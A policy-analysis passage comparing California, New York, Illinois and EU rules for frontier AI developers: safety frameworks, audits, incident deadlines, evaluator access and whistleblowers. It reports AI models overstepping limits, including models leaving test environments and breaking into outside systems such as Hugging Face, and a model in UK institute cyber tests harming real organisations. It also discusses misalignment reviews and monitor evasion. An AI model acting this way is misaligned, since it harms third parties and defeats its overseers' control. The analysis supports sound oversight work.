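Most safety frameworks rest on *if-then commitments*. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer must apply certain safeguards before continuing. A company can make such a commitment without knowing when, or whether, a model will reach the threshold, which makes the approach attractive when forecasts differ.

Google's framework, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, sets a threshold for cyberattacks that a model crosses if it can cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a company adopts a similar threshold and measures cost by the hours skilled testers need to complete a simulated attack, which is 400 without AI. Because testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability, the company treats any reduction of more than eightfold as crossing the threshold. It also promises to investigate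 further if a first test shows a reduction of more than fivefold.

| Stage of the imaginary assessment | Rule in the framework | Hours needed | Reduction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Investigate above 5-fold | 70 | 5.7-fold | The company tests again |
| Second test, with better tools and prompts | Apply safeguards above 8-fold | 45 | 8.9-fold | The company must add safeguards |
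| Test with the safeguards switched on | Release only below 2-fold | 250 | 1.6-fold | The company may release the model |

The safeguards might include filters that block requests for attack code, checks on customers who need fuller access, and stronger protection for the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

Under SB 53, the company would have to summarise this assessment in its report on the new model. If it released the model without the safeguards, it would break its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But this legal duty depends on a threshold that the company chose itself. If its framework had set the threshold at fiftyfold, the company could lawfully release the same model with no safeguards, even though the test results would be identical.

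A company can also influence the result by choosing who does the testing. A team of less skilled testers might need 900 hours without AI and 60 with it, a fifteenfold reduction. A company that wanted to stay below its threshold could therefore test with experts, who gain less from the model. A framework needs to specify the comparison group as well as the numerical threshold, and neither state law requires this.

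### What stops a company from weakening its framework

The main protection is publication, which lets competitors, journalists, customers and employees compare companies' frameworks and ask why one company's threshold is so much higher than another's. If someone sued after an accident, a court might make the same comparison, since a framework far below the industry's usual practice could help show negligence. The ban on misleading statements also prohibits a company from describing a weak safeguard as a strong one.

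These pressures have not produced strong frameworks so far. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated several companies' frameworks against risk management in other high-risk industries. The best, Anthropic's, scored 35%. The ratings suggest that voluntary publication was not enough, though they depend on what SaferAI chose to measure. Because they predate SB 53, they can only serve as a baseline for judging the law's effect.

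Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making specific ones. A promise to run a specific test by a specific date is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate evaluations", so companies' lawyers have a reason to replace numbers with vague terms as they study the new laws. Brookings raises a similar concern about whether transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate". New York's requirement for detail works against this incentive, but California has no equivalent.

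An early dispute about SB 53 involved this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, the company's framework required safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework. It read that requirement as applying only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take its complaint to court, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

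Companies can also change a framework that has become inconvenient. Both state laws give them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Neither law requires anyone to approve the change or accept the justification. Both laws also leave unclear whether the old version still binds the company during those 30 days. A developer could argue that it was free to loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification at the end of the 30 days.

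Some companies have loosened their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The argument has some merit, but commitments that can be loosened in response to competitors protect the public least when competition is strongest, which is when the public most needs protection.

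A law should not forbid every change to a developer's framework. New evidence may show that a threshold was too low or that a safeguard does nothing, and a developer that could never relax a promise would promise less at the start. Legislators could instead require developers to give notice before a weaker version takes effect, and let the regulator suspend the change while it examines the reasons. They could also keep a version of the ban in SB 1047 as a minimum standard, so that following a weak framework would no longer be a complete defence.

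### Article 55 and the EU code of practice

The EU starts with the general duty that California and New York left out. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The code of practice specifies much of what words such as "adequate" leave open.

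Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. They published three drafts and took written comments on each. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some civil society groups criticised as privileged access. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act. On August 1, the Commission and representatives of the member states confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

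The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns Article 55, and it contains ten commitments.

| Duty in Article 55 | What the safety and security chapter adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Identify risks, test for them with qualified staff and enough time and computing power, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Write a framework with measurable risk levels, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is |
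| Keep the model secure | State which attackers the company intends to withstand, and protect the weights against them |
| Report serious incidents | Follow set deadlines and describe the cause and response |
| All of these | Give the AI Office a report on each model, assign responsibility within the company, and keep records |

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. CSIS notes that American state laws leave out large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, both of which the EU includes.

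The code still lets each company choose its own risk levels and decide what risk is acceptable. The imaginary company could put its tenfold cyber threshold in a European framework too, but it would have to justify the number to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the unredacted framework and any updates, with an explanation of the changes. If the company chose fiftyfold, the office could conclude that the company had not mitigated the risk, even if it followed its framework perfectly.

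Officials can continue adding detail after the code is finished. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides the work into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret these measures and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A duty stated in a few words in the Act has thus become a list of tasks that managers can assign to particular people.

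This level of detail is reasonable for dividing responsibility for risk, because other safety-critical industries have long experience of doing so and the European Commission report draws on their practices. But tests for dangerous capabilities are still too immature for a checklist of this kind.

### Signing the code and refusing to sign

Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until European technical standards are ready. Signing the code does not prove that a company complies, and only the standards would create a legal presumption that it does. Signing also makes supervision more predictable. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

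The first signatories, announced in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

A company that does not sign the code can show compliance by other means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the company works.

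Suppose a non-signatory wanted to skip the test with safeguards switched on and monitor users' accounts instead. It would have to persuade the AI Office that monitoring would catch attackers early enough to prevent serious harm. If it succeeded, the law would have allowed a method that nobody had thought of when the experts wrote the code. If the office was not persuaded, the non-signatory would have broken Article 55, not the code. The code is legally voluntary, but officials will probably use it as the standard for judging everyone.

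### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, as planned, although the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the original Act provided.

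The AI Office can now demand documents and require a company to correct problems. Stan notes that refusing a request for information is itself an offence that can lead to a fine, and that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

A serious incident tested the system before these powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. That would not answer Benifei's complaint if the notification arrived after the public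 announcement.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the same event. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in could also count if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. An ordinary intrusion by a model into another company's computers meets none of these conditions, even though regulators need early warnings of this kind.

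On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered both safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

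The Commission then became more forceful in public. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of the new powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents by late November.

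These steps show that the Commission is willing to request information, but not yet that it can judge what companies send back. Requesting information is the easiest of its powers to use, since officials need only write to a company. It will be harder to respond to a well-written framework that sets a threshold too high, because officials will have to explain why it is too high in terms that a court will accept. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing, which should help, but one appointment does not make up for the difference in expertise between a regulator and a large developer.

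### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who find the state laws too weak can point to the laws' low penalties as well as their lack of minimum standards. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly the average for OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If releasing a model two weeks early earned it an extra $50 million, a $1 million penalty would hardly affect its decision about when to release.

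| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a detailed framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Who decides whether the safeguards are adequate | The developer | The developer | The Commission, subject to review by the courts |
| Who can add detail | The legislature | A state office, mainly on reporting | The Commission, through guidance, codes and standards |
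| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue | $1 million per violation | $3 million per later violation | $1.5 billion |

Supporters of the state laws reply that reputation matters more than the fine. A court ruling that a company ignored its own safety promises could drive away customers and give injured people evidence for their own lawsuits. The argument is plausible for a company that sells to banks and governments, but less so for one whose customers care mainly about price and performance. Higher penalties would be a simple improvement because the state would not need to know anything more about AI. New York's legislature had approved penalties ten times as large before the governor negotiated them down.

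The EU's penalties, by contrast, are large but untested. Uuk reports that civil society groups have urged European leaders to support full enforcement. One risk of delay is that companies will learn that officials accept every framework, and Article 55 will then require no more in practice than California does.

Other critics think the duties already go too far. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main AI Act duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were harming Europe's ability to compete. Mistral signed the code a few weeks later, which suggests it found the duties manageable, or at least preferable to the uncertainty of not signing. In the United States, Brookings reports that some venture capital investors worry that startups not covered by the law will still have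 to adopt similar practices to satisfy customers and investors. OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but want federal law to replace differing state requirements.

The complaint about differing requirements is stronger in principle than in current practice. All nine of the state, European and voluntary measures that CSIS compared call for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework published in some form, so a developer can use much of the same work in California, New York and the EU. New York's law repeats whole paragraphs of California's SB 53. According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the company already did most of what the law requires. This is good evidence that complying is a small burden for Anthropic, and it also suggests that the law changed little about how the company behaves.

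The European duties cost more to meet because companies have to defend their choices to an official who can ask for more work. A small developer would find this difficult, but requiring the largest companies to do it is the main benefit of the European approach. A developer that has already measured its model's abilities and tested its safeguards should be able to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If it can't, the cost of explaining is a poor reason to release the model.

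## Who checks developers' claims

An official who asks a developer why its model is safe has little to check the answer against, because the developer holds the model, the test records and most of the expertise. For example, an outsider would have needed Anthropic's permission even to begin the search described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did in tests and training, looking for cases in which they had reached the internet.

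The public sees much less. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but the company removed some material before publishing it. Other developers disclose little about their tests. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

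| Who checks | What they need | What they produce | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | The model, ideally without its safeguards, and time to test it | Measurements of dangerous abilities | The company refuses access, or the tests miss an ability |
| Private evaluator or auditor | Internal documents, test records and interviews with staff | An opinion on the company's claims | The company limits what they can see or publish |
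| Office that receives incident reports | Prompt notice from the company | Early warning of real failures | The company does not notice the incident, or the law does not count it |
| Whistleblower | Nothing beyond what they see at work | A lead for investigators | They fear retaliation or know only part of the story |

### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, test models before release, but only if developers agree. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement when the company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine.

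Official figures suggest these bodies are small. In 2023, the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a public institute doesn't need a developer's budget, but it has to hire from the same small pool of experts.

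In the United States, Illinois and New York now make each large developer pay a share of the cost of administering their frontier AI laws. The money could pay for specialists, although the Illinois law does not require the state to hire any.

Government testers can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models, and the institute deliberately gave it internet access, which was standard practice there at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

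The institute published a report on August 4, 2026, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It deserves credit for disclosing its own failure, which the American state laws would not have required because their reporting duties apply only to developers. A government that gives an institute dangerous models to test should therefore set containment rules for the institute as well.

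### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Private evaluators face the same shortage of evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. When outside tests become too easy, evaluators have to depend more on the company they are checking.

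METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an evaluator can still achieve. In the report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. Another was that a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic was less sure about its safeguards, which it thought were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

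Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR. They worked solely from the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

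The reason for the low rating matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be severely misaligned (10% likely), capable of causing the catastrophe (1%) and able to get past the safeguards (50%). If each figure takes the earlier conditions into account, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next generation raises the 1% to 40% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2%, forty times as high. A regulator should therefore treat this kind of assurance as valid only for the models that the reviewers considered.

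The withheld examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would probably trust the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since the examples could help someone avoid its monitors. But an evaluator who has seen such material can at least tell the public whether it strengthens or weakens the company's case.

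Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, a company's power to veto reviews makes favourable ones weaker evidence, because readers cannot know whether it would have allowed a critical one to be published.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. METR had much better access, seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models of July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain the difference in their findings. A regulator enforcing a company's own framework would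 want to know that a model might have crossed a threshold. METR can publish that finding but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

Anthropic has also begun to offer closer access. It announced on October 15, before METR published either review, that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before the announcement and did not have this access.

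| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence available | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment risk (October) | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review |
| Review of automated research risk (November) | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
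| Team with near-employee access (announced in October) | Internal tools and systems | No veto over published risk analysis |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that even this access does not make METR a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot revoke.

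Gyges is right about authority. The objection about social ties is less convincing as a prediction of what METR will say, because METR published severe criticism of Anthropic even when the company held a veto. But staffing is a real constraint. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection. Six people, each reading one a minute for 1,920 hours a year, would need about 13 years to get through them. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead. An outside team would also have to use AI, preferably with a different model or its own search instructions.

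Random sampling would not solve this problem. If the four incidents that Anthropic found had each appeared in one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. Evaluators looking for rare failures need to be able to search all the company's records.

Outside reviews can also improve the company's documents. After Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the updated review. Only Anthropic's own promises obliged it to accept such corrections.

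### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. It applies this duty to developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as the main duties in California and New York. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies, so one with enough revenue that began training its first frontier model on March 1, 2029, would come under it on May 30. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

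The developer chooses the auditor. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may stop them from copying material or taking notes. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for auditors to have a colleague check their work.

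The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures from it and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and added the safeguards it promised, but does not judge whether the models are safe. A company that sets itself a lax threshold can therefore get as good a report as one that sets a strict threshold.

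The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably go further and ask whether the evidence supports a company's claim that its risk is low. The required audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can also ask for access to the report, but again with redactions. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that the legislature expected officials to obtain some, but it doesn't clearly say how. Officials who cannot see the full report will have the same difficulty as readers of Anthropic's public risk report.

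A company that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

### Why California and New York dropped audits

New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluation before Illinois did. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and does not appear in the signed text. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

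The politics had changed by the time Illinois voted. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Large developers may prefer an audit they can plan for to different duties in every state. The 2028 start date also gave developers and any future auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

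The EU has taken an intermediate position. The AI Act allows a company to evaluate its own models, but CSIS explains that the code of practice requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitably qualified experts. The second exception is realistic while experts are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

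### Independence and missing standards

A ban on financial interests does not make an auditor fully independent, because an auditor who criticises a developer may not be hired again. There are only a few large developers, so losing one as a client could seriously hurt the auditor's business. The private certifiers who approved New Zealand's leaky buildings had a similar reason to keep builders happy.

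Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted which other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Illinois law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell safety consulting to the same developer. The law also does not create a body to license auditors or inspect their work.

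Personal ties are harder to regulate than financial ones. The law requires the report to list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but it prohibits only financial conflicts. The field is so small that banning auditors with friends or former colleagues at the developer might exclude most of the competent candidates. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise for now, but it would be a better one if Illinois had given itself the power to reject an auditor whose ties are too close.

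The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come from financial accounting. Malackowski and Malackowski conclude that Illinois requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it.

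This objection applies much more to audits of safety than to audits of compliance. An accountant with some technical help can establish whether a company ran a promised test before releasing a model. But audits could strengthen companies' existing incentive to make vague promises. Illinois could reduce this incentive by requiring frameworks to contain promises that an auditor can check.

Standards can develop from repeated assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If evaluators apply the same method to several companies, they can learn which evidence is comparable and which questions companies interpret differently. Legislators would have a better basis for an auditing standard if evaluators published their methods as well as their conclusions, as Cotra's argument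 for transparency implies.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Officials can learn of a failure from an incident report long before the next annual audit. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois, which differ more than the laws' definitions do.

| Law or code | Normal deadline | Deadline for imminent danger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
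| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | August 2025 for signatories |

The enacted Illinois law normally gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, although CSIS puts the deadline at 15 days. The period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The first report can be short, with a date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the developer can amend it later. A developer should be able to file that report within three days even if its investigation takes months.

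The EU sets longer deadlines for some harms but covers a wider range of harms. The state laws cover only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model dangerously deceives its developer, so their shorter deadlines don't help with other incidents.

### Would the laws have covered the 2026 incidents?

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth on September 9. In all four, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Regulators would particularly want to know about the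 second cause because it could also lead to harm outside tests.

| Law or code | Was a report required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 15 days if the incident had qualified |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No, because neither was in force, and probably not under their definitions either | 72 hours if they had applied |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the break-ins were serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act, five days under the code |

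Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries in the four cases and found no attempt at concealment, so the cases do not seem to meet any of California's definitions of a critical safety incident. The three state laws probably would not have covered the incident in the British institute's tests either, unless it had injured someone or caused a catastrophe.

The European position is less certain. Anthropic signed the code, so the five-day deadline would run from when it learned that its model was involved in a serious breach. But the fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before the model's release. The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a company could argue that an unreleased version falls outside the reporting duty. The AI Office should settle this in guidance, because reports of dangerous behaviour during testing are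 most useful before release.

Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of records involving internet access. The company came across them while assembling material to share with METR. It announced the incident at least nine days after finding it, which would be too late for a five-day deadline unless it had already told the AI Office privately.

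The January incident would not have come to light sooner under any of these deadlines, because they all start only once the company knows of a problem. Legislators could require developers to monitor tests for unauthorised internet access, and to report any entry into an outside system even if it causes no injury. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system for near misses since 1976, also to give early warning of danger. An AI developer would need to send only a brief notice, so the effort would be small compared with the value of the warning.

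The Illinois law also lets members of the public report incidents. An organisation that noticed a break-in could tell the state even if the developer had not. But it would first have to recognise that an AI model was responsible, and in tests like these only the developer or its testing partner may know that.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see problems that a company has not disclosed to auditors or officials. California and Illinois protect employees who report them. According to CSIS, New York dropped similar protections from the final version of its RAISE Act. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because such protections cost little and can provide early warnings.

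Illinois protects workers who tell the state, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects workers who report that the developer has broken the law. The second protection may prove more useful, because it is easier for an employee to show that a company skipped a promised test than to show that skipping it might kill 50 people.

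Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must pass these reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly, except to anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. In California, employees can sue for an injunction and recover legal fees, a right that the Illinois law does not include.

The main limit is the definition of a covered employee, which in both states is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but an engineer who notices a mistake in a test environment's network settings might not. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees, and the EU has a separate whistleblowing directive that CSIS considers quite strict. Since many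 people work on a frontier model, legislators could protect anyone at the developer or its contractors who reports a serious danger in good faith.

Officials need access to a company's records to follow up on whistleblowers' reports, because whistleblowers may misjudge a risk or lack the full context. Some failures also go unnoticed by everyone inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company lowered its assessment of its past protection against known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block such misuse. Outside testers who regularly tried to get past the filters might have found the gap sooner.

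## Changing the rules when the evidence changes

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal that a law covers the wrong models or requires too little, but someone must then have the power to change it. Legislators can schedule reviews, set an expiry date, let an agency amend technical terms, or write duties that begin when officials make a particular finding. They can also authorise emergency orders for urgent dangers, though tools that work faster need more protection against abuse.

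### Updating technical terms

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 compute threshold without new legislation. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of a model's ability. It must base any change on technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and must consult experts from the member states. Under Article 97, the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

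A six-month objection period is short for a legislature but may be long for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months. At the disputed rate of sixtyfold a year, it would fall almost eightfold. The Commission should therefore choose a threshold based on the models it expects to exist when the change takes effect.

California relies on a scheduled review instead. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The legislature has to pass any change. This protects developers from an agency that wants to widen its own reach, but the legislature could take a year or more to vote on a good recommendation.

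Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This restriction stops the Under Secretary from acting on some of the evidence the bill requires them to consider. More efficient algorithms, for example, are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP proved very good at cyberattacks, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to amend the law. The restriction does keep an agency from extending expensive duties to small companies, but a power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would leave fewer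 such models uncovered.

The bill is more flexible about safety practices. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. Licensed auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete.

### Expiry dates

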